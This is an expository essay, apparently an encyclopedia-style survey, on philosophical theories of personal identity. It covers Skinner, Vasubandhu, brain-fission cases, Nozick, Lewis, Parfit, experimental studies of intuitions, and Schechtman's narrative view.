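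Psychological research suggests that some habits matter more than others to how people see each other. In Strohminger and Nichols's work on dementia, patients' relatives cared about damage to moral capacities and not about the loss of everyday abilities. By this standard, Nora's habit of mocking people matters more to how others see her than her habit of catching the 8.15 train, even if she has been catching the train for longer. The relatives were judging other people, though, and people may judge their own habits differently.

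### Skinner on the self

Skinner goes further than Wagner and tries to explain the self entirely through conditioned behaviour. He thinks we imagine an inner self giving orders when we cannot see what caused someone's behaviour, much as people once explained the wind by saying that the god Aeolus was blowing it. In his example, a nail-biter stops himself by putting his hands in his pockets, and we are tempted to think an inner self made him do it.

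Skinner proposes instead that the word "self" only stands for a "functionally unified system of responses", meaning a set of ways of behaving that the same circumstances, rewards or bodily states bring about. He says that a man who is pious in church on Sunday and ruthless in business on Monday has two systems of responses and is no more inconsistent than his surroundings. The two systems conflict when their settings meet, for instance when the sermon is about business ethics. The nail-biter has one set of responses that brings immediate satisfaction and another that comes from what his community has rewarded and punished, and no third party inside him has to decide between them.

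Skinner explains self-knowledge in a similar way. Other people ask us "What are you doing?" and reward us for answering, so we learn to observe our own behaviour. We may know nothing about behaviour that nobody has given us a reason to observe, which would explain why Nora doesn't notice that she interrupts. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) rejects the charge that his approach "assigns no role to a self or sense of self", and treats both as things to be explained.

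This account helps explain why people behave so differently from one setting to another. Its argument against an inner cause is weaker. Even if conditioning fully explains how Nora came to resolve not to drink, her resolve may be part of the reason she walks past the pub. Skinner could reply that mentioning the resolve only postpones the real explanation. That would show that the resolve has causes, but it could still have effects.

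Systems of responses also cannot determine who persists over time. The churchgoer and the businessman are two selves in Skinner's sense, even when they are the same man. To count people, Skinner refers to what we find "in a single skin" or in "the same organism". His theory therefore depends on the persistence of the body, which systems of responses do not explain.

### Vasubandhu's stream without an owner

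The Indian Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu also denied that anything inside us owns or directs our mental states, but he did not rely on the body to hold a person together. He discussed this at the end of a treatise that Hanner (2021), in *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya (Treasury of Metaphysics with Self-Commentary)*, dates to around the fourth or fifth century. Stcherbatsky (1919) translated this part into English in *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, and Parfit later quoted the translation to show that views like his own were not unique to the West.

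Vasubandhu holds that a person's life consists of physical elements, feelings, ideas, volitions and consciousness. Each lasts only for a moment and arises from earlier ones. Buddhists call such states conditioned, meaning that they depend on causes, whether or not learning is involved. He treats "soul" as a conventional name for the stream of these states, as "milk" is a name for a certain colour, smell and taste occurring together. When a fire crosses a prairie, we speak of the same fire throughout, although the flames at one end are not the flames at the other. Similarly, a name like "Devadatta", his equivalent of "John Smith", refers to a stream of momentary states.

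Vasubandhu's main argument is that we have no evidence for anything more. We can know that something exists by perceiving it or by inferring it. For example, a blind man and a sighted man may attend to the same object, but only the sighted man sees it, so we infer that he has a faculty of sight that the blind man lacks. Vasubandhu thinks nothing in our experience requires us to infer a soul in this way.

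Vasubandhu's opponents in the dialogue reply that memory requires a self. If nothing lasts, then one moment of consciousness saw the object and a different one remembers it. Vasubandhu answers that remembering has two conditions. First, the present state must be causally connected with the earlier perception. Second, the mind must be attending to the object and have an idea that resembles it or is associated with it, without pain, grief or distraction getting in the way. Neither condition produces memory without the other. The opponents object that Yajnadatta might then remember what Devadatta saw. Vasubandhu says that he could not, because their states are not related as cause and effect.

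The opponent then asks whose memory it is, if nobody has it. Vasubandhu asks what ownership means, and the opponent suggests that a man called Caitra owns a cow because he can use her for milking or driving. Vasubandhu asks where the owner of a memory is supposed to send it. The opponent says that the owner must direct it towards the thing he wants to remember. Vasubandhu mocks this answer, because the owner would already need to have the memory in order to use it to get it. For Vasubandhu, calling a memory Caitra's only means that it arose from earlier states in the stream that we call Caitra.

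He treats action in the same way. In the second part of the translation, which Stcherbatsky published in the same year, a memory leads to an inclination, the inclination to a search for what to do, and then effort and bodily energy produce the act. When someone asks why we regard one body and mind as our own and not another's, Vasubandhu replies that we do so from an ingrained habit, which attaches to the states causally connected with it. (Hume would later give a similar role to the imagination.)

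Vasubandhu's account of memory explains remembering without mentioning personal identity, so it avoids the circularity Butler objected to, as Shoemaker's quasi-memory does. It also gives a clear answer to the persistence question, which is that strictly speaking nobody persists. Lewis took a whole series of person stages to be a real thing, but Vasubandhu held that the series is real only in name, and that the belief that it is more than that is at the root of our harmful desires.

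Vasubandhu still has to say what makes a series one series, if only to name it. His reply about Yajnadatta doesn't settle this, because causes often run from one person to another. If Devadatta describes an elephant to Yajnadatta, what Devadatta saw has caused an idea in Yajnadatta's mind. Restricting the relevant causes to those within one living body would conflict with Vasubandhu's belief in rebirth. The Buddha said that he had once been a teacher named Sunetra, and Vasubandhu takes this to mean that both lives belonged to a single series of momentary states. Restricting them to causes that normally produce memories would not be enough either. In the imagined operation that gives Nora a copy of Tomas's memory of Lisbon harbour, the memory trace produces a memory in the usual way, but Nora and Tomas remain two people.

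## Fission: one person continued by two

Any theory on which a person continues through a series of causally connected mental states needs an account of what happens if the series divides. Bernard Williams raised the problem in *Personal Identity and Individuation* (1956–7). He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up one morning and claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the English conspirator executed in 1606 for plotting to blow up Parliament. Everything Charles says that historians can check turns out to be right. The same thing could happen that morning to his brother Robert. Each brother would then have an equal claim to be Fawkes, but they could not both be him, because then Charles would be Robert. Williams concluded that neither brother would be Fawkes, and that even if nothing had happened to Robert, we should say that Charles had only become extraordinarily like Fawkes.

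Most defenders of psychological continuity can accept this verdict. Nothing in the story carries Fawkes's experiences to Charles's brain, so Charles has no quasi-memories of the Gunpowder Plot. The problem is harder if two people inherit one mind through a cause that these philosophers already accept.

### The divided brain

Suppose Nora has a disease that is destroying her body but not her brain. On most psychological theories, surgeons could save her by moving her cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which memory and thought mainly depend, into a body that has lost its own. They could also save her by moving one hemisphere and destroying the other, if one was enough to carry her memories and character. Now suppose they move each hemisphere into a different body. Two patients wake up, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lefty and Righty. Each seems to remember joining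 the Quakers and plans to go back to the legal advice charity, and each has these mental states because Nora had them.

Surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, even the left one, which controls speech. We have no doubt that the patient who wakes up is the one who went to sleep, so a person can survive with one hemisphere. These operations, known as hemispherectomies, do not show how much of a healthy adult's memory and character either hemisphere could carry alone. Many of the patients are children, whose remaining hemisphere may have taken over work from the damaged one. Fission is less fanciful than a soul changing bodies, but it is still imaginary. Nobody has moved a hemisphere into another head, where it would have to work with an unfamiliar brainstem.

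The case is a problem because these five claims cannot all be true:

1. One person, Nora, goes into the operation.
2. Lefty and Righty are each psychologically continuous with Nora.
3. Anyone who is psychologically continuous with Nora is Nora.
4. Lefty and Righty are two different people.
5. If Nora is Lefty and Nora is Righty, then Lefty is Righty.

Lines 2 and 3 imply that Nora is both Lefty and Righty. By line 5, Lefty is then Righty, which contradicts line 4.

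Line 5 follows from the symmetry and transitivity of identity, so few philosophers question it. Someone could reject line 4 by saying that Lefty and Righty are parts of a single scattered person, a possibility Merricks considers. Parfit had some sympathy with this idea when the division is brief. Weaver and Turri recount his example in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. He imagined running out of time in a maths exam and disconnecting his hemispheres so that each could try a different way of solving the last problem, then reuniting them and writing down the answer. Parfit thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, since there was one body and the mind was soon whole again. But Lefty and Righty could live at opposite ends of the earth and never meet, and he thought it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

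Most replies reject line 3. Animalists think Nora stays behind with an empty head, so she is neither patient. Roderick Chisholm thought someone in her position would be one of the two, although we could not find out which. Psychological theorists usually try to keep line 3 for ordinary cases and make an exception for fission. Lewis rejects line 1 instead, which lets him keep more of the theory.

### The non-branching clause

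The exception is the non-branching clause, which says that a later person is you only if no one else at that time is equally continuous with you. With this clause, neither Lefty nor Righty is Nora. She ceases to exist when the surgeons divide her cerebrum, and two new people come into existence with apparent memories of her life. Applying the clause requires knowing that Lefty and Righty are two people, but this does not make the theory circular, because we can count people who exist at the same time without knowing what it takes for one of them to persist.

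The clause has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose one team of surgeons has successfully transplanted the right hemisphere, and a second team is still working on the left. Under the clause, Nora survives as Righty if the second team fails, but dies if it succeeds. Yet we would normally expect her chances to improve as surgeons save more of her brain, and the second team's work has no effect on the patient in the other operating theatre.

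Moving one hemisphere and leaving the other in Nora's head would kill her too. If Shoemaker is right that copying can continue a person, a technician could even end Nora's life by copying the contents of her brain onto someone else's while she sat in the waiting room. The woman in the waiting room would still be alive and unharmed, but she would no longer be Nora.

### The closest continuer

The theory in Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) avoids the result about the waiting room. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) sets out the theory as a series of questions: whether anyone continues the earlier person, whether anyone is close enough to her to count, and, if more than one person is, whether one of them is closer than the rest. Nora persists as her closest continuer, if there is one and it is close enough. If two continuers tie, neither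 is Nora. The woman in the waiting room has Nora's brain and body as well as her memories, so she is a much closer continuer than the copy.

Nozick thinks that people differ in how much weight they give to their bodies, memories and so on when measuring closeness, and that their own weights help determine who they will be. Two people could therefore give different answers about the same kind of operation and both be right about themselves. Nozick also says that a closest continuer "must decisively beat out the competition", so being slightly closer than a rival is not enough.

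However, on this theory, whether someone is Nora can still depend on whether another person exists. Suppose Nora's left hemisphere carries 800 of her 1,000 mental states, her right hemisphere carries 600, and 500 would be close enough for a survivor to be Nora. If only the right hemisphere survives, Righty is Nora. If both survive, Lefty is Nora, and Righty is a new person who mistakes Nora's past for her own. Even a nurse who knew everything about Righty's body and mind and everything about Nora's past would need to find out whether Lefty existed to know whether Righty was Nora.

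Nozick answered with an example about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose three members reach Istanbul, keep meeting, and hear that all the others are dead. They say they are now the Vienna Circle. Later they learn that nine members had been meeting in America all along. So the Istanbul group was not the Vienna Circle, though nothing about its own meetings has changed.

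The example works well for clubs, where we don't mind if the answer depends partly on who else has a claim to the name, but it is less convincing for people. A death on the other side of the world can make a woman a widow without her knowing, but she remains the same woman. On Nozick's theory, what happens in another hospital determines which woman is in the bed, and whether she existed the day before.

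### Lewis's two people

Lewis argues that two people go into the operation. In *Survival and Identity*, he distinguishes two relations between person stages. The R-relation is psychological continuity and connectedness. The I-relation holds between two stages if both are parts of a single person. Lewis argues that the two relations hold between exactly the same stages, so philosophers who think continuity matters and those who think identity matters can both be right.

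To make the two relations coincide, he defines a person as a maximal R-interrelated aggregate of stages. An aggregate is R-interrelated if every stage in it has the R-relation to every other, and maximal if no larger R-interrelated aggregate contains it. Nora's stages from last Tuesday are R-interrelated, but they do not make up a person, because adding Wednesday's stages would give a larger R-interrelated aggregate.

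To apply this definition to fission, we divide the stages into three groups: those before the operation, Lefty's after it, and Righty's after it. Each early stage is R-related to all of Lefty's later stages and all of Righty's, but none of Lefty's later stages is R-related to any of Righty's. The early stages and Lefty's later stages therefore make up one person, and the early stages and Righty's later stages make up another. All three groups together do not make up a person, because they contain stages that are not R-related to each other. Gilmore points out in *Homunculi are people too!* that this verdict follows from Lewis's definition and is not an ad hoc addition.

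On Lewis's account, two people were already sitting in Nora's chair before the operation, and the surgeons only separated them. Lewis compares them to two roads that share a stretch and then fork. Before the operation they share their stages, so they have the same body and think the same thoughts, and neither can tell that there are two of them. The number of people in the chair today depends on whether the surgeons operate next month, much as the number of roads that share a stretch of tarmac depends on whether it forks further along.

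Lewis defends this number, which may seem obviously wrong, by saying that we don't always count by identity. Suppose a man asks how many roads he must cross to reach a shop. If two roads share the stretch in front of him, the useful answer is "one". Similarly, Lewis says that when we count people at a time, we count those who share a stage at that time as one. Counted this way, one person goes into the operation and two come out, even though there are two people throughout.

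Lewis also had to deal with connectedness fading over time. His example is Methuselah, who according to the Bible lived for 969 years. New memories crowd out old ones, so that at 150 he can recall hardly anything from before he was twenty. His character and ambitions change just as thoroughly. Lewis supposes for simplicity that two of Methuselah's stages are R-related if and only if they are no more than 137 years apart. His whole life is then not R-interrelated, so it is not the life of a person. But every stretch of exactly 137 years is a person, because all its stages are R-related to one another and any longer stretch would include stages that are not.

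The first of these people lasts from Methuselah's birth to age 137, and the last from age 832 to 969. One begins at every moment between his birth and age 832, so there are infinitely many. All those who begin when Methuselah is between 363 and 500 share his stage at the moment he turns 500, and if we count people who share a stage as one, there is only one person at that moment.

The figure of 137 is arbitrary, and a stricter standard of connectedness would give shorter-lived people. Lewis wanted this result. Parfit had argued that identity is all-or-nothing while what matters in survival comes in degrees. On Lewis's account, whether two stages belong to one person can also be a matter of degree. He thought ordinary lives were too short for this to make a difference, but that requires a more generous standard than Parfit's cut-off. Under Parfit's cut-off, no person in Nora's chair would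 last seven years.

### Whose survival?

Parfit replied to Lewis in 1976 with a case in which Lefty dies a week after the operation and Righty lives for another forty years. Shortly before the operation, the stage they share strongly desires to survive. On Lewis's view, this desire belongs to both of them. Righty clearly gets what she wanted. Lewis must say that Lefty does too, because her stage before the operation is I-related to stages decades later. But those later stages belong to Righty. If Lefty wanted to survive in the ordinary sense, it is hard to see how someone else's long life could satisfy her.

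Lewis answered in 1983 that Lefty could not have had exactly the ordinary desire. The shared stage does the thinking for both women, so it cannot want one thing for Lefty and another for Righty. If they know about the operation, the closest they can come to an ordinary desire to survive is a plural one, and it has two versions:

- Weak: let at least one of us survive.
- Strong: let all of us survive.

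Righty's long life satisfies the weak desire. Once Lefty is dead, nothing satisfies the strong desire for either of them. Since Righty plainly has what matters in survival, Lewis concludes that the desire they share must be mainly the weak one.

If they do not know about the operation, they will think "let me survive". Lewis says nothing can satisfy this desire, because it presupposes that only one person is thinking it. He concludes that they must also have the weak desire, without being aware of it, and that the rest of us must have it too. To show that the weak desire is not so strange, he borrows a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company periodically records your mind, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who would be fairly content with this policy mainly wants the weak kind of survival.

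The difficulty remains even if Lewis is right about what a shared stage can think. Suppose two sisters are shipwrecked and each hopes that at least one of them will reach the shore. If only one does, the sister who drowns gets what she hoped for but does not survive. Lewis wanted to reconcile Parfit's view with the ordinary belief that identity is what matters, but to do so he has to replace the desire for one's own survival with a desire that someone else's survival can satisfy.

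Sider's stage view avoids Parfit's objection. Sider identifies Nora with her present momentary stage, so only one person goes into the operation. "Nora once drank" is true because an earlier stage drank. Similarly, "Nora will be Lefty" is true because of a later stage of Lefty's, and "Nora will be Righty" is true because of a later stage of Righty's. It does not follow that Lefty is Righty, because "will be" expresses a relation between different stages rather than identity, and this relation need not be transitive. Nora can therefore have the singular desire that she survive, and either patient's survival will satisfy it.

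The stage view has trouble with counting over time. If Nora sits alone in her office all morning, one person has been there, but a very large number of stages have. Sider concedes that sentences like this are about whole series of stages. The stage view also implies that, strictly speaking, each of us exists only for a moment and persists only in the sense that other stages follow.

### Splitting thoughts and short-lived thinkers

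Lewis's answer to Parfit assumes that Lefty and Righty share a single thought before the operation. *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* casts doubt on this with the example of Tom, who stays awake while surgeons divide and transplant his brain, and calms himself by thinking that grass is green. Both patients are still thinking it when they notice each other. Tom's thought cannot have become both patients' thoughts, for the same reason that Tom cannot be both patients. It would be arbitrary to say that it became only one patient's, and it seems wrong to say that it ended, since nothing interrupted him.

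The paper argues, following Peter Geach, that thoughts do not have parts spread out in time. Someone who thinks that grass is green does not think "grass" first and "green" afterwards, and she does not seem to have many shorter thoughts with the same content. So although it would be natural for Lewis to say that two thoughts shared their early parts, as the two people did, the paper concludes that his best option is to say that there were two thoughts from the start, both depending on the same brain state.

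If that is right, Lewis can no longer rely on the claim that a single thought cannot be a desire on behalf of Lefty and a different desire on behalf of Righty. Lefty would have a desire of her own, and Righty's long life would not obviously satisfy it. However, the argument works only if we can tell by reflection how many thoughts we are having. Someone who accepts that there may be two people in her chair without her noticing has little reason to trust her count of her thoughts.

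Even without fission, Lewis's theory implies that there are short-lived thinkers. Nora's stages up to her next birthday do not make up a person by his definition, but they form a thing that thinks, feels pain and will soon stop existing. Mark Johnston calls such things personites. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* describes the moral worry that he and Eric Olson have raised about them. If Nora has a tooth filled today, a personite that ends tonight suffers the drilling and never enjoys the healthy tooth. Making a child do homework may be unfair for the same reason, because some of the beings who do it will be gone before it is of any use. Lewis can say that personites are not people because they are parts of something larger of the same kind. Johnston thinks they still matter morally, because a creature that feels pain cannot lose its moral importance just by being related to another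 being in some way.

Stage theorists may escape the worry, although they too accept that personites exist. Johnston argues that many endurantists, who deny that people have temporal parts, must also accept personites. The paper argues against this with an analogy. We could talk as if the successive holders of a university chair were a single long-lived professor who was British, then Canadian, and who did not exist while the chair was vacant, but it would not follow that such a being was thinking alongside each holder.

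### Parfit on what matters

Parfit accepted that neither Lefty nor Righty is Nora, but he did not think this should worry her much. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If only Righty's operation succeeds, Nora survives and has everything that matters in survival.
2. If Lefty's operation succeeds too, Nora's relation to Righty is, in itself, exactly the same.
3. The presence of a second patient cannot deprive Nora of what matters in her relation to Righty.
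4. So if both operations succeed, Nora still has everything that matters.
5. If both operations succeed, neither patient is Nora.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit uses the main objection to the non-branching clause as a reason to care less about identity. It seemed absurd that Nora's fate should depend on whether a surgeon drops a hemisphere. Parfit agrees that nothing so trivial could make the difference between a good outcome and one as bad as death. But it does determine whether she is Righty, so he concludes that being Righty was never what mattered. If Nora faced the operation, she would have no evident reason to bribe a surgeon to destroy one hemisphere, even though the non-branching clause implies that this would save her life.

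Someone might object to line 3 that a second patient causes problems. Lefty and Righty would both want Nora's job and flat, and each would think of Nora's brother as her own. These are real drawbacks, and the two might handle them badly. But identical twins who had to share everything might have the same kind of problems, which are much less serious than dying.

Parfit's other well-known example is the teletransporter. A machine on Earth scans his body and destroys it, then sends the information to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact replica from new matter. We may wonder whether he has travelled to Mars or died. In a later version, the scanner leaves him alive on Earth, where he can talk to his replica. He will soon die of a heart attack, while the replica will live for another forty years. Parfit says that the replica is clearly someone else, because when he pinches himself, the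 replica feels nothing. He still thinks that dying after such a replication would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters in his view is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause, and the replica has both.

Lefty and Righty each have part of Nora's brain, whereas the teletransporter's replica has none of Parfit's. Someone could therefore agree that Nora has what matters in fission but still refuse to step into the scanner, because they think what matters includes the continued existence of enough of one's brain. On this view, neither identity nor psychological continuity alone is what matters.

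Parfit (2007), in *Is personal identity what matters?*, also gives a more general argument. Personal identity consists in physical and psychological continuities and is not a further fact, so its importance must come from those continuities. If this is right, identity has no importance of its own even in ordinary lives, where nobody divides.

### Replies to Parfit

Lewis's and Sider's views both conflict with line 5, since each allows Nora to survive in some sense as Lefty and Righty. *Raindrops and Persons* takes almost the opposite approach, accepting that fission is survival without identity but denying that this is a radical discovery. It argues that raindrops and cells also divide, and that if people did so as often, we would describe it this way without hesitation. This may be true of how we would talk, but Parfit's conclusion is about what Nora has reason to care about. A raindrop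 has no reason to dread dividing, so the comparison does not show whether he is right.

Johnston gave a more direct reply in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997). He holds that there is no fact about whether Nora is Lefty or Righty, because our concept of a person doesn't settle such a strange case. He thinks it would be reasonable for her to extend her self-concern to both patients, but that this small adjustment to an unusual situation gives us no reason to stop caring about identity when nobody divides. Parfit can answer that if continuity is enough to justify Nora's concern in fission, it should be enough in ordinary life too, where it is just as strong. Johnston would deny that ordinary self-concern needs this sort of justification, since we care about ourselves and our friends without first asking which underlying relations make us or them worth caring about.

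Johnston also objects to Parfit's more general argument, which he calls an "argument from below". If every fact about our lives consists in facts about particles, and higher-level facts get their importance only from the facts they consist in, then nothing matters, because particles do not matter in themselves. Pain is a clear counterexample, because it is bad even if it consists in the movement of particles that are not bad. Parfit replied that he meant only cases where the higher-level and lower-level facts differ only in our concepts. He thinks that once we know all about the continuities between Nora and Righty, calling them the same person only adds a description. This reply protects the argument, but only if Parfit is right that identity is no further fact, which many of his opponents deny.

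Trenton Merricks argues in *Self and Identity* (2022) that identity is what matters. He holds that someone can appropriately anticipate a future experience from the inside, and have self-interested concern about it, only if that experience will be their own. If Righty is not Nora, then Nora should not expect to feel Righty's headaches, however closely Righty resembles her. Merricks would therefore reject line 4 if neither patient is Nora.

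Merricks still needs to explain how Lefty's existence could make Nora's anticipation a mistake. But he is an anticriterialist, who treats psychological continuity as evidence of persistence and not as what persistence consists in. He can therefore reject the non-branching clause and deny that a single successful transplant would guarantee Nora's survival. This makes his position harder to refute, but it also means Nora cannot work out from the medical facts whether she should be afraid.

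### Can people imagine one person in two places?

Philosophers on most sides of this debate assume that nobody would ordinarily say one person was in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this assumption in six online experiments with between 100 and 154 people each. In the first, a man called Derek uses a teletransporter on Earth. In one version he travels only to Venus, where his wife hugs the man who steps out. In the other, a second man steps out on Mars at the same moment, and Derek's mother hugs that man. Seventy per cent of those who read the second version chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description. But only 56 per cent ticked both planets when asked where Derek was at the end.

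Their second experiment resembled the case of Lefty and Righty. In it, doctors duplicate Derek's memories and traits in both halves of his brain and transplant each half into a new body. This time 73 per cent said that Derek hugged both women, and 51 per cent placed him in both recovery rooms. On a six-point scale, average agreement that the women were hugging the same person who had undergone the operation was 3.82, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5.

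Derek's relatives may have influenced these answers by greeting both men as Derek. In the other four experiments, he sends himself to Venus for a shirt and to Mars for a pair of trousers, though in one version he goes to collect his two children instead. Between 70 and 80 per cent said that Derek collected both. It made no difference whether the men stayed for a second or a week, or whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five. In the last experiment, which used a shorter story with exact times, 88 per cent agreed that the same person collected the shirt and the trousers.

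But the result is weaker because all these later stories end with one man stepping out of the machine on Earth with both items in his hands. Parfit gave the reunion of the two streams as one reason for saying that only one person took the maths exam, and readers of these stories have the same reason to say that only one person went shopping. No experiment leaves out both the relatives' greetings and the reunion. Some of the answers are also compatible with the transitivity of identity. On Sider's view, for example, it is true that Derek will hug his wife and true that he will hug his mother, even though a different man hugs each of them.

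Woike and colleagues asked people to imagine coming out of hyperspace as two people. Each would have some of the participant's attributes, such as their body, memories or friends, and would get the rest from a stranger. In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 of compensation between the two. They gave more to whoever had their memories and more to whoever had their personality. In the second study, 821 people had to leave an indivisible inheritance to one of the two. The odds of choosing someone were about nine and a half times as high if that person had the participant's memories, and nearly four times as high if they had the participant's personality. The body had a much smaller effect.

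On average, participants in both studies disagreed that they would be two people afterwards, though some strongly agreed. In the first study, they disagreed less when one person had their memories and the other had their personality. Woike and colleagues find that Nozick's theory fits most of the answers. Many participants looked for the closest continuer, and those who found the choice difficult were more likely to say that they would be both people or neither.

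De Freitas and Rips think people who answer "both" do not really conceive of one person as two. When they described a copy from the outside and left the original alive, 87 per cent of participants identified with the original alone and 13 per cent with both. When neither candidate had an advantage, as in Weaver and Turri's stories, "both" was again the most common answer. Asking who could get into bed with Derek's wife, instead of who Derek was, lowered the proportion answering "both" only from 62 to 57 per cent, though the drop was statistically significant in their analysis.

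In De Freitas and Rips's last experiment, participants tried to imagine being in two houses at once, then chose a picture of what they had been able to imagine. Only 26 per cent chose two separate consciousnesses. The others reported a single point of view that switched between the houses, merged them, or showed them side by side. De Freitas and Rips take this to show that people cannot represent themselves as two. But we can't imagine two strangers' experiences from the inside at the same time either, and we easily believe that both strangers exist. So failing to imagine both houses at once is weak evidence about whether someone believes she would be in both.

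## The narrative view of who someone is

Lefty and Righty would have about the same number of psychological links to Nora, but counting the links would not explain why she left her firm or why leaving mattered to her. Narrativists, who hold that we understand our lives as stories, think that an experience takes much of its meaning from the life it belongs to. In *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self*, Leuenberger gives the example of a woman who wins a marathon. Her awareness of her hours of training and her next race shapes what winning is like for her, even if she isn't thinking about them at the time. Someone who had entered on a whim would experience crossing the finish line differently.

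In an interview about her later work, Schechtman says that psychological continuity ensures only that a person's mind changes gradually. Many people find this "far too thin" to explain why we blame someone for a past act. In *Getting the Story Right*, Schroer and Schroer point out that two person stages could have all the usual psychological links even if the person never interpreted her life or tried to shape it. Most narrativists would replace psychological continuity, but Schroer and Schroer propose to refine it by adding a narrative element.

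As a defender of continuity can point out, Nora's view of her own past is one of her mental states, and so is already among the links. But the theory does not require her to have such a view. An answer to the persistence question does not need that requirement, since a baby persists without interpreting anything. The omission matters much more if we want to know what makes Nora the person she is.

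### MacIntyre, Taylor and Ricoeur

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that we often cannot tell what someone is doing unless we know a story about it. Suppose a young man at a bus stop tells you the Latin name of the common wild duck. You understand the words but not what he is doing by saying them. He may have mistaken you for someone who asked him for the name in the library yesterday, his therapist may have told him to practise talking to strangers, or he may be a spy giving a password to the wrong person. Any of these stories would explain his remark.

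MacIntyre also concludes that a whole life has the unity of a quest for the good, and that it succeeds or fails as a quest does. For him, to ask what is good for me is to ask how I can best live out that unity and complete it. But the example of the young man does not support so large a conclusion. The story that explains his remark may have begun the day before, and we can understand him without knowing whether his life as a whole is a quest for anything.

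Charles Taylor tries to close this gap in *Sources of the Self* (1989). He admits I don't need a story of my life to decide where to go in the next five minutes. But he thinks nobody can avoid caring about what is good and how close they are to it. To know where I stand, I need to know which way I have been moving, and that takes a story. Taylor also thinks we want the future to "redeem" the past. Nora once thought her years at the tax firm were wasted. When her knowledge of the tax rules lets her get a client's penalties cancelled, she begins to see those years as training.

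In *Oneself as Another* (1990), Paul Ricoeur distinguishes two senses of identity. Identity as sameness (*idem* in Latin) lets us pick something out as the same again. It covers both numerical identity and close resemblance, and in a person it includes character, the lasting dispositions by which others recognise her. Identity as selfhood (*ipse*) concerns who someone is as an agent who answers for herself. Ricoeur's main example is keeping a promise. Suppose that at thirty Nora promised a dying colleague that she would look after his daughter's finances. By thirty-five her tastes and opinions have changed and she finds the task tedious, but she does it because she gave her word, so her constancy does not depend on her tastes and opinions staying the same.

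Ricoeur thinks that narrative connects the two. A character in a novel has traits that make her recognisable and makes choices that may change them, and the plot connects these traits and choices. His distinction does not map neatly onto the persistence and characterization questions, because both numerical identity and character fall under sameness. But it does bring out how a person can define herself by what she commits to, which lists of traits omit.

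### Schechtman's four concerns

Schechtman turned these ideas into a detailed theory, which starts from four practical matters that philosophers had linked to persistence: survival, moral responsibility, self-interested concern and compensation. Compensation, for example, seems owed only to the person who bore the burden. Schechtman argues that all four in fact bear on the characterization question.

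Nora's life suggests why. A cruel joke she makes at dinner reflects on her much more than a cruel remark she makes while coming round from an anaesthetic, though both are hers in the sense that she made them. Suppose she gave up her weekends for a year at twenty-six to qualify as a tax adviser, hoping to become a partner. If the firm makes her a partner at thirty, this rewards the sacrifice as she hoped. If it sends her a late bonus at thirty-five, the money goes to the woman who gave up the weekends, but by then she no longer wants the career they were for. Someone facing severe dementia may similarly fear losing most of what she wants from survival, even if she still exists. And when Nora dreads an operation, she is partly dreading what it will do to plans she already has.

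These examples show that the four concerns depend on more than persistence, but not that persistence is irrelevant. Nora is not to blame for her brother's jokes, however well they would fit her character. We have to know who did something before we can ask how much it expresses who they are.

Schechtman answers the characterization question with the narrative self-constitution view. On this view, people make themselves persons by organising their experience as the story of a life, and an action or trait belongs to someone's identity to the extent that it has a place in that story. The story is mostly implicit. Nora does not narrate her day, but her sense of where she has come from and where she is going affects what she notices, how she feels about it and what she does next. Leuenberger illustrates the effect on action with a man whose mother considers him a talented artist. Unless he comes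 to think of himself as one, he won't see a gallery as somewhere to show his work.

### Articulation and reality

Not every story someone might live by is enough to make them who they are, so Schechtman adds two constraints. Mackenzie and Poltera discuss both in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (2010).

The articulation constraint is that a person should be able to explain, at least locally, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. She need not be able to recite her life story. If a friend asks Nora why she no longer comes to the pub, it is enough that she can answer. Schechtman's example of a failure is a man who is hostile to his brother without realising it. His hostility explains much of what he says and does, so it is part of his narrative, but he cannot make sense of it. Schechtman concludes that it belongs to him less than the parts he can explain.

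Mackenzie and Poltera reject this conclusion, and they seem to be right. The man's hostility may be central to who he is, whether or not he knows it. They think Schechtman has confused identity with autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by reflecting on one's motives. The man cannot govern a feeling he has not noticed, but that does not show the feeling is any less his. Nora's unnoticed habit of interrupting people is a milder case.

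The reality constraint requires a person's story to fit the facts. A man who thinks he is Napoleon may have a rich and connected story, with a childhood in Corsica and a defeat at Waterloo, and may be able to use it to explain everything he does. If any coherent story were enough, he would have the identity of a French emperor. Schechtman can refuse to count the imperial parts of the story towards the man's identity, because nobody alive today could have commanded an army in 1815. The encyclopedia, by contrast, suggests that a deluded man might be defined by a trait he does not have.

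The constraint also excludes wild misinterpretations, such as a paranoid person's belief that every passing car is following him. These are harder to rule out, because he may be right about the observable facts and wrong only in how he interprets them. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the interpretation involved in deciding what is real. Plantikow argues that Schechtman therefore wrongly excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood.

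The case of Elyn Saks, a law professor who has written a memoir of her schizophrenia, shows how we might keep the constraint without this result. When she was ill, Saks repeatedly believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. Mackenzie and Poltera distinguish what she believed from the fact that she believed it. The killings never happened, so they have no place in an accurate account of who she is. But she did have the delusion, and she could form an accurate view of herself only once she accepted that. Similarly, the man who thinks he is Napoleon has a conviction that may be one of the most important facts about him, even though Napoleon's victories are not part of his identity.

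### Persons, selves and Schechtman's later views

In *Stories, Lives, and Basic Survival* (2007), Schechtman divided her theory into accounts of persons and selves. To have the narrative of a person, someone must recognise that she continues through time, that what she did earlier affects her present rights and duties, and that the future will affect her. She need not feel close to her past or care much about it. To have the narrative of a self, she must also have what Schechtman calls empathic access to her past, so that she still feels its concerns from the inside. This narrative excludes any part of her past from which she feels alienated.

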